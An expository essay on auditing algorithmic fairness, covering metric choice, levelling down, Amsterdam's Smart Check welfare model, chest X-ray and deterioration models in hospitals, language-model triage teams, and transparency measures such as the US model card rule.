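An auditor who has chosen a measure can still misread it. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups. Such a model gives each person the true risk among people with the same recorded features.

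Suppose a hospital uses a model that predicts a disease from a blood test alone. In every age group, 60% of people who test positive have the disease, as do 10% of those who test negative. The model flags everyone who tests positive, which is 500 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger ones.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 350 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 300 / 350 = 86% | 60 / 150 = 40% |
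| False positive rate | 200 / 650 = 31% | 40 / 850 = 4.7% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

No other rule based on this test would make fewer errors, and the model treats patients with the same test result alike. It still misses most cases among younger patients, because most of those who have the disease test negative. Solving that problem for them requires a better test, not just a different model.

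Pfohl and colleagues worked out when to expect such gaps from the best possible model.

| How the groups differ | Is the model calibrated within each group? | Are sensitivity and false positive rates equal? |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of patients differs, but the same features mean the same risk | Yes | Not in general |
| The same features mean different risks | Only if the model knows the group | Not in general |
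| Base rates differ, but the disease looks the same in both groups | Only if the model knows the group | Only if the model does not know the group |
| Base rates are equal, but the disease looks different | Only if the model knows the group | Not in general |

A developer can't always choose whether a model has access to group membership. If the features reveal it, as X-rays reveal race, the best possible model makes the same predictions as one given the group as an input.

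To check whether the mix of patients explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to resemble one group, then comparing the model's results on the reweighted population with its results on that group. In the blood-test example, this would remove the gap. On US census data, reweighting explained more of the racial gaps in a model of income than in a model of public health insurance. But a bad model can also pass this check. A model that flagged only people who tested negative would show no gap after reweighting.

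Differences in defendants' age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge explain part of the COMPAS gap. Chouldechova found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for these differences.

These comparisons all depend on the label. Chouldechova warns that the COMPAS data record arrests, not crimes, and that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 24% and 16%, so the measures would conflict because of a difference that exists only in the records. Some apparent false positives would also be people who reoffended without getting caught.

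An audit can also miss errors that arise because some people are missing from the data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in a community are ill, but 100 of them never see a doctor and so have no record. The records cover 900 people, of whom 100 are ill. A model trained on these records would put the average risk at 11% instead of 20%, and an audit using the same records could find it perfectly calibrated. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this kind of error from the data without knowing how people were left out.

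These problems affect audits of chest X-ray models. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 models on images from two US hospitals that record race. False positive rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 percentage points. But ranking accuracy did not differ significantly by race for any model at either hospital.

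As in the earlier X-ray studies, the group with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' images and 28% of White patients' images. It caught 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. An auditor would therefore conclude that the model favoured Hispanic patients if they compared false alarms, but White patients if they compared missed disease. The sensitivity gaps are less certain than the false positive gaps, because no sensitivity gap was statistically significant for either hospital's patients as a whole.

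This pattern suggests that the models rank patients about equally well in each group but give some groups lower scores overall, so a shared threshold is stricter for those groups. Training on racially balanced images did not remove the gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking the threshold before retraining a model, although they did not test whether changing it helps. They also haven't shown that ranking accuracy is equal. At the first hospital, the typical gap in ranking accuracy was 0.06, but a gap had to reach about 0.08 to count as significant.

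The same study found two ways auditors can create misleading gaps. When the researchers pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in ranking accuracy, which may reflect differences between hospitals. They also shuffled the race records among patients, so any remaining gap was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still showed a significant false positive gap 52% of the time, because many patients had several images. The rate fell to 5% when the test kept each patient's images together.

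### From the harm to the measure

The right measure depends on what happens to people when the model is wrong, as in Roy and colleagues' three hospital examples. Neher and Wolfson (2026) take this view of clinical models in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*. They focus on calibration within groups, but say the choice of measure depends on the intended use.

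For a serious but treatable disease, the worst error is usually a missed case, so the auditor should compare sensitivity across groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives the example of a model that catches 90% of cases in one group and 60% in another. Sick people in the second group are four times as likely to go undiagnosed.

When help is scarce, the auditor should check whether people with the same score have the same need, as Obermeyer and colleagues did by counting chronic conditions. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) proposes a measure for this purpose, intended to show whether a model allocates limited care in line with established ethical principles. The auditor also needs comparisons between groups, like those in Wang and colleagues' heart-risk test, because everyone competes for the same places.

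When the harm is wrongful arrest, the auditor should compare false positive rates, because the people at risk are innocent. Equal precision does little to protect them, since it allows many more false accusations in a group with a higher base rate. Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates can lead to unequal punishment. If a COMPAS flag added 12 months to every sentence, Black defendants with no later arrest would serve an average of 12 × (0.448 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, more than White defendants with no later arrest. But if a flag from the same tool led to drug treatment or other support, a missed case could be the greater harm, and the auditor should compare sensitivity.

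An auditor has fewer measures of equality to choose from when testing a car's pedestrian detector. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a person, the false alarm can't be assigned to a group, so there is no separate false positive rate for children or for people with dark skin. The auditor can measure the share of pedestrians in each group that the detector misses, by day and by night, at a distance where the car can still stop. Equal miss rates are not enough, because a detector that missed 10% of adults and 10% of children would be dangerous to both.

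### Equality that helps nobody

A developer can also make a model more equal by making it worse for the group it serves best. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and illustrate it with a lung cancer model that misses more cases in Black patients than in White patients. Suppose the model catches 70% of cancers in Black patients and 85% in White patients. The developer lowers the threshold for Black patients until the model catches 78% of their cancers, but going further would produce too many false alarms. The developer could close the remaining gap by reducing the model's sensitivity for White patients to 78%. The model would then miss 70 more cases per 1,000 White patients with cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

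Developers can do this without intending to. Requiring equal sensitivity sets no minimum level, so a model that caught no cancers in either group would pass. Fairness software typically looks for the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing the model's least certain decisions in both groups sacrifices the least accuracy, but it helps one group and hurts the other.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both cases, the gap between groups narrowed partly because results for the better-served group got worse. Standard reports often give only the size of the gap, which hides such losses. The researchers also cite a study of image models in which most fairness methods lowered average sensitivity for every group.

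A loss to one group is not levelling down if another group benefits. For example, when a clinic has a fixed number of scans, giving fewer to one group can free some for another. That exchange may or may not be fair.

Levelling down has also happened in practice. Meta agreed in a settlement to reduce demographic differences in who saw certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system narrowed the differences but raised advertisers' costs, which reduced people's exposure to ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing. The settlement's measures did not rule this out. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examined a simplified ad platform and found that requiring it to keep showing the same total number of these ads prevented it from achieving equality just by showing fewer, and shifted the burden of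 fairness from users to the platform.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. For example, an audit could require a sensitivity of at least 80% in each group. A developer whose model fell short for one group would have to improve it for that group, and would gain nothing by making it worse for others. The audit would also need a limit on false alarms, because a model that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%.

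A minimum standard is also easier to test than equality between groups. If a model's true sensitivity is 90% in every group, an audit needs about 110 true cases from each group to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 80%. If sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in another, the audit needs 199 true cases from each to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

The main weakness of a minimum standard is that it permits large gaps between groups that all meet the minimum. A model with a sensitivity of 98% for one group and 81% for another would pass, even if the developer could easily improve the lower figure. An audit should therefore also report the gap, and the developer should have to explain why it remains. Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that equality measures are useful as a warning, but they object to using them to decide which model to deploy.

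Minimum standards also suit some decisions better than others. Catching more cancers is good for patients in every group, but a minimum approval rate for loans could push a lender to approve people who can't repay.

### What evidence can settle

Better evidence can resolve some of these disagreements. Researchers can check a label like spending against a more direct measure of health, such as blood tests. They can test whether a gap remains among similar patients, and whether changing the threshold narrows it. They can also follow people after a decision to learn how much harm each kind of error does.

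Estimates of harm can change the threshold considerably. Chouldechova cites research estimating that failing to flag a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If this ratio is r and the scores are calibrated, total harm is lowest when staff flag everyone whose risk exceeds 1 / (1 + r). The threshold would be 28% for a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% for 15. In Broward County, where about half of the Black defendants and two fifths of the White defendants had a new arrest, a 6% threshold could flag nearly everyone.

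But measuring these harms does not determine how to weigh them. A false alarm can keep a defendant in jail for months, while a missed reoffender can injure someone else, and adding the two harms together assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Evidence also can't determine how high a minimum standard should be, or whether a court should offset differences in base rates that come from poverty or unequal policing. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately did not recommend one kind of fairness over another, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

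An organisation that deploys a model has to make these choices anyway, because every threshold distributes errors in some way. It should state its choice and its reasons before the audit, so that patients or defendants who disagree can challenge a specific choice.

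## Does a pass before release hold up in use?

An audit before release measures how a model treated the people in one set of records. Hospitals, welfare offices and police forces then use the model on other people, often with different equipment and alongside other software. If its results for different groups then change, a pass is little help in predicting who will be harmed, even if the auditor chose the measure carefully.

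### Chest X-ray models at new hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to identify fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or the absence of visible disease. It then tested them on five other X-ray collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

In Boston, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest adults and the oldest patients. Training methods designed to suppress demographic shortcuts could close that gap with little loss of ranking accuracy.

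Models that ranked patients well in Boston also tended to do so in the other collections, but their fairness was much less predictable. For each of 16 combinations of a finding and a patient attribute, the researchers calculated the correlation between models' gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were positive but below 0.5, so in half the combinations, a good result in Boston was either weak evidence of fairness elsewhere or evidence against it. The evidence on race is thinner than the evidence on age and sex, because only one of the outside collections records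 race.

One model shows how a gap can open. In California, where the researchers had trained it, the model wrongly labelled sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 points. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. In general,

new gap = old gap + (change for one group − change for the other)

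A test in the setting where a model was developed measures only the gap between groups in that setting. A model with no gap there will have none in a new setting only if the move affects both groups equally.

The researchers also asked how a developer who has only home data should choose between models. Across 42 combinations of outside collection, finding and attribute, picking the model whose internal numbers carried the least information about patients' age, sex or race led to smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than picking the model with the smallest gap at home. This is a reason to look inside the model, although a buyer with local images could do better still by testing the candidates on them.

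Later studies have had similar results. Lotfinia and colleagues tested X-ray models at two hospitals and found a significant racial gap in false positives in about twice as many models at one hospital as at the other. Reviews of how models perform at new sites have mostly covered overall accuracy. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy people correctly left unflagged) at outside sites, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests. A buyer can therefore expect more false alarms, but would need results by group to know which patients they affect.

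### What changes between the test and use

A gap between groups can appear at a new hospital because its patients are different, even if the model detects each kind of case as well as before. Suppose a model catches 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. At the first hospital, half the cases in each group are severe, so sensitivity is 70% for both. At the second, group A has the same mix of cases, but only 20% of group B's cases are severe, perhaps because a local screening programme finds them early. Sensitivity for group B is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, which leaves a 12-point gap that testing at the first hospital would not have shown.

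Equipment can have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* describes an MRI model that performed worse on scanners not made by GE. If a hospital had GE scanners in its main building and another brand in a clinic that serves a poorer district, the model would perform worse for lower-income patients.

Two hospitals may also use the same label for different things. One might record pneumonia only after a positive laboratory test, while the other accepts a doctor's judgement. A model trained at the first would seem to miss cases at the second. If doctors there diagnosed one group without a laboratory test more often than other groups, the model would seem biased against that group. An auditor would have to review the records to find out whether the problem lay in the model or the definition.

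Developers fit corrections for bias to the old data, so the corrections can fail for the same reasons. Suppose a model's rate of wrongly flagging people is five percentage points higher for group B than for group A, and the developer shifts the scores to remove that difference. If the uncorrected difference among next year's applicants would have been only two points, the corrected model's rate will be three points higher for group A. Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam.

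### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers review welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the faulty applications and treat groups more fairly.

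The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a readable type of model and gave it 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. It measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reanalysed the results with the city's help. These are its figures for the original model.

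| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

By the city's measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong than one on a non-Dutch applicant, so comparing precision suggests the opposite bias.

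The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

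To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the rest, it did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in precision grew, and so did a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

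The model had now passed, and *Researchworthiness*, its public entry in the Algorithm Register, stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding faulty applications. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

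The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account. It says the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance, but they may differ less on bias than they seem to. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, a ratio of 1.22. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 points, so chance could explain it. If the rates were 33% and 27%, the same ratio, the interval would run from about +1.5 to +10.5 points, and chance would be a poor explanation. In either case, the city could not show that the model was fair, which was its condition for continuing.

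The model probably flagged too many people because, as Lighthouse Reports concludes, its threshold was too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the surplus of flags. The reversal is harder to explain. It may come from an overcorrection or from the label, which the city admitted left room for subjective judgement. The reanalysis is also limited because privacy law kept the individual records inside the city. The city therefore ran the journalists' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

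Smart Check is good evidence both for auditing a model before release and for continuing to measure after it passes. Without the trial on old applications, the city would have put a model with a nearly twofold gap into use. If it had stopped measuring after the corrected model passed, it would have put that model into permanent use. The result also depended on which groups the city examined, as the parents' case shows. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equalising results by nationality could leave bias against people in more than one group, such as migrant women.

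Some objections did not depend on test results. In March 2022, before there were any, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates asked the city to stop. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone this way was disproportionate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that abandoning it was also a choice. The city went back to caseworkers. By its own analysis, their mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals, groups that the model had also wrongly flagged more often in the pilot.

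### Teams of language models

A model's behaviour can also change when developers connect it to other software. In some newer medical systems, several copies of a language model discuss a case before the system decides, in the hope that the group will correct individual mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) tested whether such discussion also corrects bias.

They took 120 real emergency cases and made versions that differed only in the word for the patient's race. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first judged the case separately, then read each other's answers over two rounds, and a final step combined their views into one decision. The researchers tried five models and four ways of conferring:

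- every copy reads all the others
- each reads its two neighbours in a ring
- each reads only the one before it in a chain
- a central copy reads the other four.

They ran each of the 20 combinations three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the team on average gave the Black version of a patient more urgent care than the White version, and in the other three the averages were equal. No way of conferring removed the gap. For each model, at least one way left the gap at least as large as in the separate answers, but which one did so varied by model.

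The gaps were small, with an average difference for each combination of between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on the five-level triage scale. A difference of 0.05 is like moving one Black patient in 20 up by one level. The 60 runs share the same 120 cases and five models, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments. Even so, a bias this consistent is hard to explain by chance.

Wang and colleagues argue against treating more urgent care for Black patients as a benefit or a correction for past neglect, because the patients' needs were identical and a bed or a doctor's time given to one person because of a label is unavailable to another. Compared with the triage levels that hospital staff had assigned, the models more often chose a level that was too urgent for the Black version. The direction of the effect can differ in other settings. In the Boston admissions experiment, adding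 race lowered the predicted chance of admission for Black patients.

A reviewer who saw only one version of each patient would have found nothing wrong, because each decision was medically plausible and the models were about equally accurate for both races. The bias appears only when someone runs the whole system on both versions and compares the answers. In one follow-up, the team's decision differed between the versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 written explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

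A paired-version test of each model alone would still have revealed the bias and its direction, because the separate answers already leaned the same way. It would not have predicted the size of the gap after the copies' discussion. It would also have missed a shift by sex. The single models showed no bias between men and women, but when a central copy ran the discussion, recommendations for scans shifted towards men during the first round. The shift had disappeared by the final decision, so it would not have changed anyone's care.

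Several obvious repairs failed. Telling the final step to be fair, or deleting every mention of race from its input, changed the gap by about 0.02 at most. By then the patient's race had already affected ordinary numbers the copies produced, such as a triage level, so deleting words could not remove its effect. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

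The repair that worked gave each copy a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or without a stated race. When every copy read all the others, the gap shrank by 67% to 94%. In the chain, where the five views were never combined, the gap remained for two models and grew for three.

Those percentages compare two different measures. A repaired team reads all the versions and makes one decision, so there is no longer a Black and a White decision to compare. The researchers instead measured how far the copy given a Black patient still disagreed with the copy given a White one. They also tested two simpler methods, removing race before the first copy reads the case and averaging the decisions for the different versions. Both eliminate the gap by design, with about the same accuracy. The more elaborate repair might be useful when other details in the notes reveal a patient's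 race, but the experiment did not test that.

### A warning system with even sensitivity in use

CHARTwatch is a better argument for careful preparation. A large Toronto hospital used this early warning model on its general medicine wards from late 2020 to mid-2022. It estimated each patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care, and a high score prompted staff to reassess the patient following a set procedure. *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* (Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2025) checked how the model had performed for different groups.

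Sensitivity was broadly similar by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. Specificity was lower among the oldest patients, so they had more false alarms. These may be acceptable if an alarm leads to an extra check, but less so if it leads to unnecessary antibiotics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics more often after the launch. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, with no clear difference between groups. New orders recording what treatment a patient would want in an emergency rose from 2.7% to 27.5% among homeless patients, with no significant change among others.

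The result is encouraging but limited. The hospital had no reliable data on race or language, and too few patients died or went to intensive care for the study to examine combinations of attributes. With so few events, the study could have missed a real gap for a small group. It compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the fall in deaths.

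CHARTwatch also had an easier task than many products. The hospital's own team built it, so the patients, equipment and records in use closely resembled those in development, and death is a less disputable outcome than "investigation worthy". The team also monitored the software, and *From compute to care* reports that it was running for 99.6% of its first 584 days. That figure doesn't show whether the system was fair, which takes far more work to check.

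A commercial model that does the same job did less well. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's Deterioration Index, and Epic did not report its performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd et al., 2023). Byrd and colleagues tested the index at eight hospitals in the US Midwest and found that measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity.

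Developers can do more of this testing themselves. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes an early warning model built with data from seven hospitals and tested at 21, first on nearly 1.8 million past admissions and then on new ones. Its developers note that most warning scores in use had never been tested on new patients or in important subgroups.

### How many hospitals check

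US hospitals report more checks than they did a few years ago, but the increase is smaller than the headline figures suggest. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. In the 2024 survey, the most recent with figures on testing, 82% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy and 74% for bias.

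The 74% includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. Another 21% did not know whether anyone had checked for bias. Only 57% had evaluated all or most of their models for bias, up from 44% a year earlier, while 71% had done so for accuracy. These figures are self-reported, and a hospital can report an evaluation without having enough cases from any small group to find a gap.

Small, rural and independent hospitals are less likely to use these models, and those that do are less likely to test them, even though testing may matter most there. Runquist therefore proposes a tiered approach, with less demanding steps for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients.

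Hospitals also have more AI to check. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use was writing up notes from recorded consultations. Auditing these notes takes different methods from auditing a sepsis score.

### Local tests, silent trials, monitoring and withholding

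The easiest check is to run the model on the hospital's own past records before anyone relies on it. This would reveal many of the problems caused by differences in patients, equipment or labels. It would have shown the eight hospitals in Byrd's study how the Deterioration Index performed for their patients. But past records go out of date, and they can't show what staff will do with the scores.

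A silent trial solves the first of these problems. The model scores new patients while staff work without seeing its output, and the hospital later compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Amsterdam's first test was similar, although it used past applications.

Hiding the scores from staff during a trial matters because a model in use changes the outcomes by which people judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would get worse without extra care. Staff act on the flags and prevent 20 of those cases, so only 40 patients get worse and precision appears to fall from 60% to 40%. If staff respond faster for one group, precision will seem to fall further for that group, even though its members have benefited. In a silent trial the scores don't affect care, so this effect doesn't distort the comparison between groups. But patients get no benefit from a good model while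 the trial lasts, and the hospital still doesn't know how staff will respond to it.

Monitoring after release covers what a silent trial leaves out, including later changes in patients, equipment or software. In the 2024 survey, 79% of hospitals using predictive models said they evaluated or monitored at least some of them after introduction, though they may not have checked results by group. Monitoring can be very slow for small groups. At the rate in the earlier sepsis example, a hospital with 12,000 admissions a year would wait more than five years for enough true cases from the small ethnic group to detect a ten-point gap. The supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. Pooling counts with other hospitals would shorten the wait.

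If a test finds that a model works badly for a group, the hospital can withhold it from that group, which researchers call selective deployment. Whether this helps depends on how well staff do without the model. Suppose doctors alone catch 60% of cases in both groups, and with the model they catch 85% in group A and 70% in group B. Withholding the model from group B would remove a product that works less well for that group, but doctors would miss another 100 cases for every 1,000 people in the group who have the disease. If the model instead misled doctors into catching only 50% of cases in group B, withholding it would be right. Amsterdam could make this kind of comparison because it had tested its caseworkers as well as its model.

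*Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) proposes using the model for everyone, with safety nets for the groups it serves less well, while the hospital collects data to improve it. For example, a radiologist could do a second reading whenever the model clears a patient from one of those groups. This keeps the benefit for group B in the first case, but it takes staff time and works only if the second reader does not simply defer to the model. The hospital also needs to know each patient's group.

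Withholding the model from group B can also leave a hospital with no evidence about whether a later version works for them. The hospital can avoid this by running the model on group B without showing clinicians the scores, then checking the scores against what happens to those patients.

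## Does transparency prevent harm?

Many hospitals can't test a model properly on their own patients, so they depend on what its developer tells them. Supporters of disclosure expect it to push developers to fix their models, help buyers refuse bad ones, let outsiders check the claims and help injured people get redress. People who favour looking inside the model add that users who can see the reasons for an output can reject a bad one. The evidence for these benefits is uneven, and there is only one well-documented case in which making a flaw public led to a remedy for the people it affected.

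### Naming companies in public

*Gender Shades* tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex and named the companies. In August 2018, six months after the results came out, Raji and Buolamwini tested their programs again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), along with those of two other companies. They used the same 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

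| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Every company's error rate for lighter-skinned men was below 1% in each test, so the gap between the groups shrank as the error rates for darker-skinned women fell. The test included about 270 photos of darker-skinned women, and the improvements were far larger than chance would produce with that many photos.

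It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the publicity. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point. Face analysis was getting better everywhere, and a company that knew which photos the auditors used could have tuned its software to similar ones. But Amazon and Kairos could read the first audit too, and their products still had large gaps six months later. Microsoft and IBM also publicly described changes to their training data after the audit. This is fairly good evidence that naming a company can make it repair a product. The tests don't show whether those repairs prevented injuries, because neither test followed anyone the software had misjudged.

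### A public formula and a corrected waiting list

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. Until 2021, the standard US formula also included race, multiplying the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level.

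In the US, an adult can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or when dialysis begins. Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, and the formula gives 18 before the race term. The White patient can start building up waiting time, but the Black patient can't yet, because the race term raises her estimate to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. She qualifies when the figure before the race term falls to 17.3. If kidney function falls by two points a year, that is about 16 months after the White patient qualified at 20.

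Medical journals had printed the formula, so anyone could see the race term and work out its effect. Some medical students did, and at their urging Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, stopped using the term in 2017. In 2021 a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race. In 2022 the national transplant network banned race-based estimates for its waiting list. From January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black patients whose waiting time had started late because of the old formula, and to correct their waiting times. By mid-March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,300 patients had received corrections averaging two years.

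This is the strongest case for transparency. People outside the institutions found the flaw by reading the formula, and identifiable patients got a remedy. But an earlier formula with a race term had been public since 1999, so the rule stayed in place for about two decades after the information became public.

Openness also did not settle which kind of equality to aim for. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared the formulas with direct measurements of kidney function in 4,050 people in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The old formula's estimates were typically 3.7 points too high for Black patients and 0.5 too high for everyone else. The new formula's were 3.6 points too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for everyone else. The difference in error between the groups grew from about 3 points to more than 7, although it now favours Black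 patients who need a place on the transplant list. A low estimate could count against them in other decisions, such as whether a drug is safe for their kidneys. The corrections also did not increase the supply of kidneys, so each patient who moved up the list moved ahead of someone else.

### The US model card rule

The largest attempt to give buyers test results came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US agency that certifies the software hospitals use for medical records. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all general hospitals and about three quarters of office-based doctors use certified products, according to an ONC report cited by the California Department of Justice (2026).

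A rule that ONC finalised in December 2023 required certified software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool supplied by the software's developer, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how developers had validated it, how well it performed, and how they would maintain it. Developers also had to say how they had tried to make the output fair. They could mark some entries, including results on outside data, as unavailable. This requirement and a second one, to manage the tools' risks, took effect in January 2025.

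Within a year, ONC proposed to withdraw both. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes a wider plan to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. ONC finalised the rule on 26 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's audit office. As of early December, the model card duty is still formally in force, with about three weeks left.

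ONC backed down on much of the rest. The final rule drops 14 criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but keeps the privacy and security requirements that hospitals had defended. It still removes the model card requirement, which a large majority of the public comments wanted to keep, according to Nonalgorithmic. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to build and maintain screens that show model card information to clinicians, or regularly review that information and their risk management. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not from removing the cards alone.

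### The government's reasons

The December 2025 proposal relied partly on presidential orders. The president had revoked two orders that ONC cited when it created the duty, and had issued a new one directing agencies to remove obstacles to AI. The proposal gave four other reasons.

The first was that nobody seemed to use the cards. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to read them during care. ONC also said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an entry.

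ONC's second reason was that the expected benefits had not appeared. It had predicted that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. ONC now said it had found no research showing that the cards improved how hospitals evaluate AI, and no public evidence that they had led anyone to remove a deficient model or test one on local data.

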